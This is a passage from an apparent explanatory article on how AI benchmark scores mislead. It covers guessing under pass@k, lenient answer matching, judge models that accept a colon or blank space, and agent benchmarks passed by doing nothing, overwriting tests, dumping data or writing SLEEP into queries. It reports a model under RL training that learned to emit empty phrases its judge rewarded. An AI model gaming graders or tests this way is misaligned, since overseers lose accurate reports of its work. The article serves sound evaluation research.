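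The Cover@τ score that pure guessing earns depends on the threshold. A uniform guesser on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time on every question, so its Cover@0.2 is 100% and its Cover@0.3 is zero. With 30 possible answers, the drop comes at a threshold of 0.033. A threshold is informative only if it is clearly above the guessing rate. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ also depends only on final answers. They point to another 2025 proposal, CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the written reasoning is also correct. The researchers who proposed it argued that the apparent decline after training was an artefact of plain Pass@k.

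### Later evidence and what the crossing shows

Work in 2026 supports parts of both positions. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) accepts that training can make a model lose solutions, and sorts problems by how often the base model solved them to find where the losses occur. They were concentrated on problems that the base model solved in between about 0.2% and 10% of attempts. The lower limit is the rate at which the base model was still reasonably likely to solve a problem within 256 attempts.

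Zhou attributes the loss to how seldom rare solutions appear in training. GRPO, a common training method, makes a small group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that did better than the rest. If the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a group of eight contains no success 92% of the time. All eight attempts then get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes its output less varied, and the rare solution may vanish before any group includes it. Zhou tested this explanation by keeping the model close to its base version on problems where eight attempts by the base model had all failed. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and the score at many attempts, compared with ordinary GRPO. The loss therefore seems to be a side effect of a particular way of training, and at least partly avoidable. However,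 an automatic check of answers identified the rare successes, so some may have been lucky.

In other experiments, trained models were still ahead after a few dozen attempts. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, trained four small models, and even ordinary GRPO beat the base model at 32 attempts on all six tests. Many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found came after more than 32 attempts, so the two results are compatible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also from 2026, disagrees with Yue and colleagues, claiming in its full title that training on problems ordered by a curriculum can take a model "beyond the base model".

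The crossing is informative. Dragoi and colleagues proved that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is also at least as high for every k. So when two models' pass@k curves cross, the models' Cover@τ curves must cross too. The trained model solves more problems reliably, while the base model solves more problems at least occasionally.

A base model that overtakes its trained version when given many attempts may only be guessing, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the trained model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 40. The base model solves the same 60 problems on 30% of its attempts and the other 40 on 1%. With one attempt, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 18%. With 128 attempts, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 89%. If each of the 40 hard problems has about 100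 plausible answers, blind guessing among them would produce the 1% success rate. If the 1% consists of sound solutions, the base model has abilities that the trained one has lost. The scores are identical in both cases, so only examining the solutions can distinguish them.

The crossing's practical significance depends on whether the user has a way to check answers. A user with good software tests or a proof assistant, and enough money for hundreds of attempts, is better off with the base model in this example. But 99% of that model's attempts at the hard problems are wrong, and a user without a checker can't tell which answer is right. Yue and colleagues' programming results come closest to showing a practical loss from training, because programmers often have tests.

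Whether a problem counts as "out of reach" also depends on the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and would then appear unable to solve it. Yue and colleagues also mostly used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with fairly short training on public problem sets, and left open whether much more training would take a model beyond its base model. Their results show that several methods common in 2025 narrowed what those models produced, but don't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

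### Dropping multiple choice and limiting k

Some researchers have changed their tests to prevent guessing. *ProxyThinker* (2025), a paper on guiding a large model with a small one, removed every multiple-choice question from a visual mathematics benchmark before calculating pass@k, which left 114 problems. Yue and colleagues had earlier removed the multiple-choice questions from their own set of visual problems.

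*MaP* (2025) supports treating the two kinds of test differently. It uses Kendall's rank correlation to measure how steadily a model's score rises during training, where 1 means an unbroken rise. On GSM8K, where guessing rarely works, extra attempts reduced noise, and the correlation rose from 0.50 with one attempt to 0.72 with 16. On CMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing often works, extra attempts added noise, and the correlation fell from 0.50 with one attempt to 0.30 with four. *MaP* therefore recommends pass@k only for mathematics and programming.

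Other papers limit k. Le and colleagues stop at 32, arguing that larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to hit on the right answer and make models harder to tell apart. This limit works well for whole-number answers up to 999, where random guessing would score only 3%. But they also report pass@32 on GPQA-Diamond, a science test whose questions normally come with four options, and their best model scores 84.9%. If the prompts included the options, random guessing would score 99.99% and beat every model in the comparison, because a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option gains nothing from further attempts.

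*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (November 2026) stops at eight attempts to save computing time and still uses pass@k to measure how far training expands a model's reasoning. With eight attempts, random guessing gets 90% on four-option questions. But a model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has only an 8% chance of solving it in eight, so the test misses most of the rare solutions at issue in the dispute.

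## 2016–2026: Lenient matching of answers, from word overlap to judge models

Pass@k requires a way to tell which attempts are right. Software tests and proof assistants can do this for code and proofs, but a question such as "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" has many acceptable answers. Evaluators therefore need a rule for answer matching, or deciding whether a free-form answer agrees with the reference answer. Such a rule can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and either error can make progress look larger than it is.

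The earlier formula for an inflated score, *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, covered only failures that receive credit. If the rule also rejects a share *r* of the right answers, the reported score is

*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

If *s* is 0.5 and *r* and *f* are both 0.2, this gives 0.5. The average is exactly right, even though one mark in five is wrong. These errors matter little to a reader who wants only the average, but researchers also use the individual marks to train models and test other systems.

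### Six rules and their mistakes

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, popularised two scoring rules. Normalised exact match ignores capitalisation, punctuation and articles, but otherwise requires the answer to be identical to the reference. Token F1 gives partial credit by combining precision and recall over the words that the answer and the reference share, regardless of order. ROUGE is a family of overlap scores devised in 2004 for judging summaries. Its variant ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

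These rules suited systems that copied a short phrase from a passage. Chatbots tend to answer in sentences, so some evaluators accept any answer that contains the reference. For arithmetic problems, a common shortcut is to extract the last number in the response. The newest approach is to give a judge model the question, the answer and usually the reference, and ask whether the answer is right.

Each rule produces both kinds of mistake. The table's examples about a novel, a map and a television series come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test detectors of false answers. The colon is one of several near-empty answers that another team tried on judge models in 2025. The other examples are invented.

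| Rule | Wrong answer accepted | Right answer rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised exact match | "1.5 million" for "15 million", once the rule has deleted the decimal point | "It was Robert Downey Jr." for "Robert Downey Jr." |
| Token F1 | "France beat Germany" for "Germany beat France" (F1 of 1) | "Elevation" for "Relief", as something a topographic map shows (F1 of 0) |
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | "23 episodes" for "24 episodes" (0.5) | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" for "1813" (0.15) |
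| Contains the reference | "Either 1812 or 1813" for "1813" | "Twenty-four" for "24" |
| Last number | "She has 40 left of the original 42" for "42" | "She has 42 left of the original 50" for "42" |
| Judge model | ":" for any answer at all | "24 episodes", if the reference wrongly gives 23 |

Evaluators often combine matching rules so that one makes up for the strictness of another. *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025) asks models to translate words between English and more than 2,700 other languages. It accepts an exact match, a reference inside a longer answer, an inflected form and, for translations into English, a dictionary synonym. An answer counts as an inflected form if a string-comparison program rates its similarity to the reference at least 75 out of 100. The program's basic formula gives "house" and "mouse" a score of 80, which would pass.

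Chang and Bafna also checked samples of the marks by hand, which few benchmark developers report doing. For words translated on their own, the rules wrongly accepted 2.5% of answers and wrongly rejected 2.5%. For words translated within a sentence, the figures were 10.7% and 1.7%, or about 13 and 2 of the 121 answers checked. They consider these rates low, but the net error of nine percentage points for words within a sentence is large because the models' average scores on that task ranged from about 2% to 29%.

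### Hallucination detectors and their labels

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false. A hallucination detector rates how likely each answer is to be false, without seeing the reference answer. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were false. Many labelled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was below 0.3. A detector could then score well by predicting which answers would fall below that threshold.

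*The Illusion of Progress* tested the same detectors against two sets of labels. The researchers used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer several thousand questions from each of three datasets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labelled every answer twice, once with the ROUGE-L rule and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge that was given the reference answer. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

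Three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions to test whether ROUGE or the judge labelled them better. Agreement with the human marks was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge, figures consistent with a chance-corrected scale on which 1 is perfect. People found 70 hallucinations. ROUGE flagged 167 answers as hallucinations, 100 of which were right, and the judge flagged 91, 24 of which were right. Each missed only three hallucinations. ROUGE's main fault in this sample was therefore labelling right answers as false, although the paper's text describes it as failing to detect many hallucinations. The sample deliberately over-represented answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so at least one of them would agree more with people on ordinary answers.

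The cause is mostly length. If an answer of *n* words contains the whole reference of *m* words in order, its recall is 1 and its precision is *m*/*n*, so

ROUGE-L F1 = 2*m* / (*m* + *n*)

An answer's word-overlap score falls below the 0.3 threshold once the answer is more than 5.67 times as long as the reference. If the reference is a single word, a correct six-word answer counts as a hallucination. In the experiments, answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were right.

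Mistral tended to answer in sentences even when the prompt asked for brevity. On NQ-Open, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of its answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted were labeled "hallucination" under ROUGE.

### How the detectors fared

The study covered six detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were, given the probabilities it assigned to them. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy measure uncertainty over ten sampled answers, and semantic entropy does this by comparing the answers' meanings. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary between samples. LogDet and eRank use the spread of the representations within one answer. The researchers added a seventh method that uses only the length of the answer and treats longer answers as more likely to be false.

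The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the three datasets, when the prompt contained no example answers. A random detector would get 0.5.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
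| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With Mistral's answers, every detector did worse under the judge's labels. The largest drop on a single dataset was for perplexity on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. The score fell 31% from its original value, and the detector's lead over random guessing fell 76%, from 0.352 to 0.084. Llama's answers were shorter and the effect was milder, with three detectors scoring lower and three scoring higher.

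Under ROUGE labels, answer length beat all six detectors on both models, which makes sense because the labels depend so heavily on length. Several of the detectors were partly measuring length too. Eigenscore's ratings correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, the ROC area on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

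Answer length has some skill at identifying false answers, which do tend to be longer. Under the judge's labels, it scores about 0.64 for both models. It still beat length-normalised entropy, eRank and LogDet on both models, so the complexity of those three methods brought little benefit.

How much of the progress was an illusion depends on the method. Semantic entropy, from 2024, ranks first on both models under the judge's labels, ahead of the two older uncertainty measures, so that advance looks real. Eigenscore, also from 2024, beats perplexity on Llama's answers under ROUGE labels but loses to it under the judge's. The researchers behind the study had themselves adapted a third method, eRank, for this purpose. It looked promising until they replaced the ROUGE labels with the judge's, and they present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

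The corrected scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels, which were wrong for 27 of the 200 hand-marked answers. The human marks and the arithmetic of the 0.3 threshold also count against ROUGE, so the case against it doesn't depend on those labels being perfect. Replacing ROUGE with another automatic text score would not have helped much, because BLEU, BERTScore and SummaC agreed with the judge less than ROUGE did in most cases.

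### A marker that erred in only one direction

Researchers sometimes have to build their own answer key, which can add unintended leniency. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested agents that answer business questions by writing SQL queries. The benchmark, DABStep, keeps its answers secret, so Ye reconstructed them from public leaderboard files. Ye kept an answer only if the official grader had marked it right and at least 75% of the submissions marked right agreed on it. The resulting key covered 401 of the 450 tasks.

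Ye then checked the key by submitting two complete runs of one model for official grading. In the first run, the agent could look up the company's rules one at a time. Ye's marker wrongly accepted 19 of the 401 answers and wrongly rejected none. All 19 were among the 332 hard tasks, where the agent had 193 right answers by Ye's marking and 174 by the official marking, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. In the second run, which put the company's whole manual into the prompt, the difference was 3.0 points, or 10 answers, all of them wrongly accepted by Ye's marker.

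Both gradings used the same program, so the fault lay in the key. The program rounds two numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. This tolerance was harmless until it was applied twice. Suppose the true answer is 219.36. The official grader would accept a submission of 219, which could then enter the reconstructed key. When Ye's marker later compared an answer of 218.71 with that key, it would round the answer to 219 and accept it.

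The error hardly affected Ye's conclusion. By official marks on all 378 hard tasks, the first condition scored 51.9% and the second 18.8%, and the lenient key had widened the gap by less than three points. The error would have mattered much more in a comparison between two methods a few points apart, because the lenient key raised the better condition's score more. Ye's check is unusual in giving the size and direction of the error as well as an agreement rate. The two gradings agreed on 95.3% of answers, and every disagreement was in the same direction, which the agreement rate alone doesn't show.

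### Judge models, with and without a reference

Judge models can recognise that "elevation" and "relief" mean the same thing on a map, which no word-overlap rule can do. Their reliability depends heavily on whether they are given the reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared judging with and without the reference using Scott's π, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two markers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

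The first comparison used MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, had an agreement score with the program of 0.98 when given the reference answer, but only 0.72 without it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference. A multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26, and 85% of its errors favoured the model being tested, since a model can often pick the right option without being able to produce the answer.

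For questions with answers in ordinary language, researchers marked 800 model responses by hand on two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. When given the reference answer, recent judge models agreed with a human about as well as a second human did. Without it, even strong judges did clearly worse, and more than 80% of their errors were lenient ones, in which they accepted a wrong answer.

On GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points and several models changed rank when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. But this comparison covers only questions specific enough to have one right answer without the options, and removing the others cut the datasets by more than half. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a model tries to exploit the judge, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

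### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered such exploitation by accident, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, and a judge model with access to the reference answers decided which of its answers to reward. During training, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, yet the judge kept approving them.

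They then tried ten such responses on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were opening phrases, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contains information about the question, so the share a judge accepts is a no-skill score. The table shows this score beside the judges' agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance.

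| Judge model | Agreement with humans | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

LLaMA3-70B did worst on a blank space, which it accepted as a correct answer to 95.1% of AIME problems. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average, with false acceptance rates of 6.0% and 12.4%, but their worst-case rates were 37.3% and 57.7%.

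A judge's agreement with humans doesn't show how often it accepts near-empty answers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same agreement, but one accepts near-empty answers more than four times as often as the other. The agreement test used a language model's ordinary attempts, which almost never include answers such as a single colon. For the same reason, the rates in the table don't mean that these judges inflated benchmark scores by the same amounts. The risk is greatest when a developer uses the judge to train a model, because training favours whatever the judge rewards.

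Some obvious precautions didn't work reliably. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did worse as a judge than the 7-billion version. Asking the larger model to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered its average acceptance rate on some question sets but raised it on GSM8K, from 87.6% to 95.5%. Showing it only the answer and the reference, without the question, worked much better for mathematics, and its rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares its own solution with the reference. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, hiding the question only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

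Zhao and colleagues got the best results from retraining. They took 20,000 worked solutions, cut each after its first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. The retrained judge, Master-RM-7B (last in the table), almost never accepts a near-empty answer and agrees with people as well as GPT-4o does. They tested it on only one family of tricks. All the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently. Anyone using a judge model can measure its no-skill score in a few minutes by submitting blank answers. Judges that mark agents' work or decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful need the same check.

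The same study gives a reason not to go back to fixed rules. On VerifyBench, a collection of answers marked by people, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 94% of the time, compared with 67% for Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions. VerifyBench includes answers in words, which Math-Verify wasn't designed to handle, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

### Right answers marked wrong

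Strict matching has hidden a great deal of models' ability in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked faculty members and graduate researchers to review answers on six physics benchmarks. One problem was to find the tension in a rope around three balls. The reference answer was √6*P*/18, where *P* is the weight of a ball, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, but the benchmark's program compared their written form and gave the model zero.

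Marking errors of this kind changed both the scores and the ranking on PHYBench, the benchmark that contains this problem:

| Model | Original score on PHYBench | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

The original scores put GPT-5.6-Sol 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correction, the three models are nearly level. The formula's *r* was large and differed between models, probably because they tended to write formulas differently.

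Across the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the reviewers examined 152 cases and attributed only four to a mistake by the model. But for these benchmarks and one other, they looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They could therefore find correct answers that had been marked wrong but not the reverse, so their review could only raise the score.

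Some of the rise also comes from removing questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. If the model had got all 86 removed questions wrong, removing them would alone have raised its score to about 82%. On PHYBench, only 13 of 100 questions were removed, which could raise a score of 26.5% to at most 30.5%, so nearly all of the improvement there must come from better marking.

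A judge model can't score answers reliably if the reference is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Ansari and colleagues reviewed the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed-matter theory. They repaired the question or reference in 29 cases and removed one question. With the same judge before and after the review, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

As models improve, a mismatch between a model's answer and the reference answer is more likely to come from an error in the reference answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and the best agent got 49 right. With so few problems, a single error in the answer key can change a score by two percentage points.

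Chandra and colleagues avoided a judge model because they thought it would add a source of error. Instead, they changed the problems so that every answer was a number or a short list of numbers that was hard to guess. This removed the problem of equivalent formulas, but some ambiguity remained. After the final runs, they found that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so they widened the answer key to accept the ones the agents had used. This was probably fairer than marking those answers wrong. But widening a key after seeing the answers can help only the systems whose answers the evaluators saw, so a later agent that chose a third convention might get no credit.

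### When only the baseline suffers

Overly strict marking usually makes a model look worse than it is. It can also exaggerate an improvement if it lowers the old system's score more than the new one's. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems but writes a third of its right answers in a form the marker can't read. It scores 40%. If training teaches it only to use the expected format, its score rises by 20 points to 60%, even though it solves no more problems than before.

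In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, three of the researchers behind the answer-matching study, argued that something like this had happened in research on reinforcement learning. They reviewed seven widely shared papers that reported better reasoning, including some that reported gains from random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the score published by its developer or found in other standard evaluations. In quite a few, the trained model scored below what the starting model achieved under a proper evaluation.

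The baselines were low partly because of strict marking, but also because of poor prompts and unsuitable sampling temperatures. Better settings could therefore have produced much of the reported gain without any training. The critique removes the main evidence that the training improved reasoning, though it doesn't show that the training had no effect.

The hallucination study shows how much the format of answers can affect scores. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt raised Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open from 7.8% to 20.9% under the ROUGE rule, but lowered it from 39.0% to 35.8% under the judge model. A team using ROUGE would have reported that the examples nearly tripled the model's accuracy, when the main change was that its answers got shorter.

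Ye nearly published a result of this kind. In a 12-task pilot, an early version of the marker was stricter than the benchmark's own and gave the look-up condition a statistically significant advantage that didn't hold under the official rules. The documentation in that condition specified how to format an answer, while agents in the other conditions had to improvise. In the full experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, 40.5% of the credited hard-task answers in the manual condition passed only because of the scorer's tolerance, compared with 10.6% in the look-up condition. Exact matching would have lowered the manual score from 23.8% to about 14% and the look-up score from 68.4% to about 61%, so the look-up score would have been more than four times the manual score instead of about three times.

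## 2024–2026: Agent benchmarks that reward doing nothing

An evaluator can compare a chatbot's answer with a reference, but an AI agent is supposed to get something done with tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Benchmarks judge agents mainly by the results they leave behind. There are three common ways to do this, and each can give credit for nothing:

- The evaluator compares the final state of a database or website with the correct one. If the correct outcome is no change, an agent that never acts will pass.
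- The evaluator searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text. If the task requires no text, silence passes. If it requires a short string, a reply that contains everything passes.
- The evaluator runs software tests on the agent's code. If the tests check too little, broken code passes.

### An airline agent that never replies

τ-bench, from 2024, tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The agent gets the company's rules, access to its database and a simulated customer with a request. It passes a task if the database ends in the correct state and, on some tasks, if its replies also contain a required text.

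In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, check whether the ticket is refundable, and refuse if it isn't. Refusing is correct in this case, so the database should end up unchanged, and the task doesn't require the agent's reply to include any specific text. An agent that exits without reading the customer's message therefore passes too.

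Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks work this way, so an agent that returns immediately gets exactly those scores. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which talked to the customers, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

Another agent outputs all the data it can reach, which a real airline would regard as a serious data leak. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail ones. The extra points come from tasks where the required text is copied straight from the database and can be as short as "4". The evaluator only checks whether the reply contains that text.

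The 38% is a no-skill score, and it doesn't mean that every agent's result was 38 points too high. An agent that checks the ticket and refuses the refund deserves to pass, and an agent that gives a refund against the rules does fail these tasks. But a crash, a misunderstanding or a failure to reply passes just as a correct refusal does. Judging by the score alone, anywhere from none to all of GPT-4o's 35% could have come from such tasks. An evaluator could separate the cases by also checking that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it was refusing.

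Giving no credit for inaction would not solve the problem either. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of agents, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) point out that web agent benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The leak does the user much more harm than the refusal.

### Why more attempts don't expose the fault

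Repeated attempts help reveal an agent that succeeds by luck, because its pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed, falls quickly as *k* grows. But the do-nothing agent passes the same 38% of airline tasks every time, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 38% for any *k*.

Requiring repeated success can even make inaction look better. The table compares the do-nothing agent with an invented agent that has a 60% chance of completing each task properly:

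| Attempts per task | Do-nothing agent, pass@k | Do-nothing agent, pass^k | 60% agent, pass@k | 60% agent, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

If all four attempts must succeed, the do-nothing agent scores almost three times as high as the agent that usually helps the customer. A real agent succeeds more often on some tasks than on others, so its pass^k would fall more slowly than in this example, but the do-nothing agent's perfect consistency would still be an advantage.

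### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

The do-nothing agent was part of a wider review by Zhu and colleagues, who collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won academic awards. They examined ten of them in detail with a 43-item checklist, according to the team's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*.

The checklist separates two ways a score can mislead. A benchmark has task validity if agents can complete its tasks when, and only when, they have the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if a pass means that the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues treat τ-bench's refund task as a failure of task validity, because an agent that knows nothing about ticket rules can succeed. A software test that accepts a broken fix is a failure of outcome validity. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity,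 and seven had faults in outcome validity.

These are the main errors that they measured, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Fault | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Serves customers | Inaction passes, and so does outputting all the data | Up to 38 or 40 too high |
| KernelBench | Writes programs for graphics chips | Test inputs miss many errors | About 31 too high |
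| WebArena | Uses websites | Loose text matching, and a judge model that accepts empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operates a computer | Websites have changed, so correct actions fail | 28 too low |

Zhu and colleagues summarise these as errors of up to 100% in relative terms, so in the worst case none of the reported score is genuine. But the figures measure different things. Those for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are the scores of agents that exploit the fault and do nothing else. The KernelBench figure comes from programs that another team had generated and published as correct. The OSWorld figure may be an upper limit, because website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), and a real agent's score would be 28 points too low only if it had handled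 all 13 correctly.

KernelBench can also reward a program that does no work. It runs each program on random numbers and compares the output with that of a correct program. One of the functions subtracts 2 from a number and replaces any negative result with zero. If the random inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a program that returns zero without calculating anything passes every test for that function.

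A no-skill baseline, which is the score of a trivial agent such as one that does nothing, would have revealed several of these faults before release. The checklist requires developers to report one, but only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, met this requirement, by including results for a search engine. The review describes the benchmarks as they were in 2025, and their developers may have fixed some since.

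Zhu and colleagues then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which some of them had helped create and which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. One type of attack extracts information from a database by timing its replies. For example, an attacker can tell the database to wait five seconds if the first letter of the password is A, so a slow reply confirms the guess. The evaluator checked only whether SLEEP, the command for waiting, appeared in the database's log. An agent could therefore pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it.

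This fault raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. A second one let agents pass by contacting a server directly instead of making the web application do it, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. Zhu and colleagues put the total reduction in overestimation at 33 percentage points, so the two effects evidently overlap or come from different runs. Either way, the benchmark had wrongly counted about a third of all attempts as successful attacks.

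### Software tests that accept broken repairs

The do-nothing agent scores zero on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI explains that each task has some tests that fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, and others that check that the rest of the program still works. A patch, or proposed code change, has to pass both groups, and an agent that changes nothing fails the first. A no-skill baseline therefore doesn't reveal the benchmark's leniency, which benefits agents that do part of the job.

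The developers who fixed the original problem wrote the tests to check their own solution, not to catch every wrong one. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) adds that the benchmark runs only the test files those developers changed, so a patch can break another part of the program and still pass.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked 877 accepted patches from three systems. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. The researchers then generated inputs on which 260 patches behaved differently from the official repair, and 215 of those patches had passed all the tests.

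A patch can differ from the official repair and still be correct, because the official repair may do things that nobody asked for. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong, four right and 51 uncertain. If those 77 are typical of all 215, about 15% of all the accepted patches were wrong, or 31% if every uncertain one was too. The range is wide mostly because some issue descriptions don't specify what the program should do.

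*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger audit on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. GPT-5 wrote extra tests for each task, including tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. A model then wrote deliberately wrong patches, and each time one passed, the model wrote another test to reject it.

In one task, the new tests caught 25 patches that had passed the original test. The official repair converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, because the channel it uses accepts only text. The 25 patches lack this conversion and would fail if the password was stored as a number, but the original test tried only a password that was already text. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A careful programmer would probably have handled them anyway, though a strict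 critic could say that the new test enforces an unstated requirement.

They looked for this problem by inspecting the new tests for all 500 tasks. In 53 tasks, the tests demanded details specific to the official repair, and they revised or removed those tests. The table shows the results with and without these tasks, alongside UTBoost, an earlier project that also added tests:

| Tests applied to the 11,041 accepted patches | Patches rejected | Share rejected | Average fall in an agent's score |
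|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS, without the 53 tasks | 1,683 | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS, with the 53 tasks repaired | 2,184 | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The measured error rate for the same patches ranges from almost zero to one-fifth, depending on how hard the auditors search. *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched even harder, looking for any input on which a patch behaved differently from the official repair, and reports overturning 26.8% of the accepted patches. It counts every such difference as an error, even those people might judge acceptable. A reasonable cautious estimate is that about 15% of accepted patches are wrong, which both the smaller study and the stricter version of SWE-ABS support.

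The extra tests changed the ranking as well as the scores. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed position. The original top five were only 2.4 points apart but lost 12 to 16.6 points each, so small differences in how often their broken patches had passed were enough to reorder them. The old and new rankings of all 30 agents had a correlation of 0.82, so the original leaderboard separated strong agents from weak ones fairly well but did not reliably identify the best one.

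### A high score for a missing library

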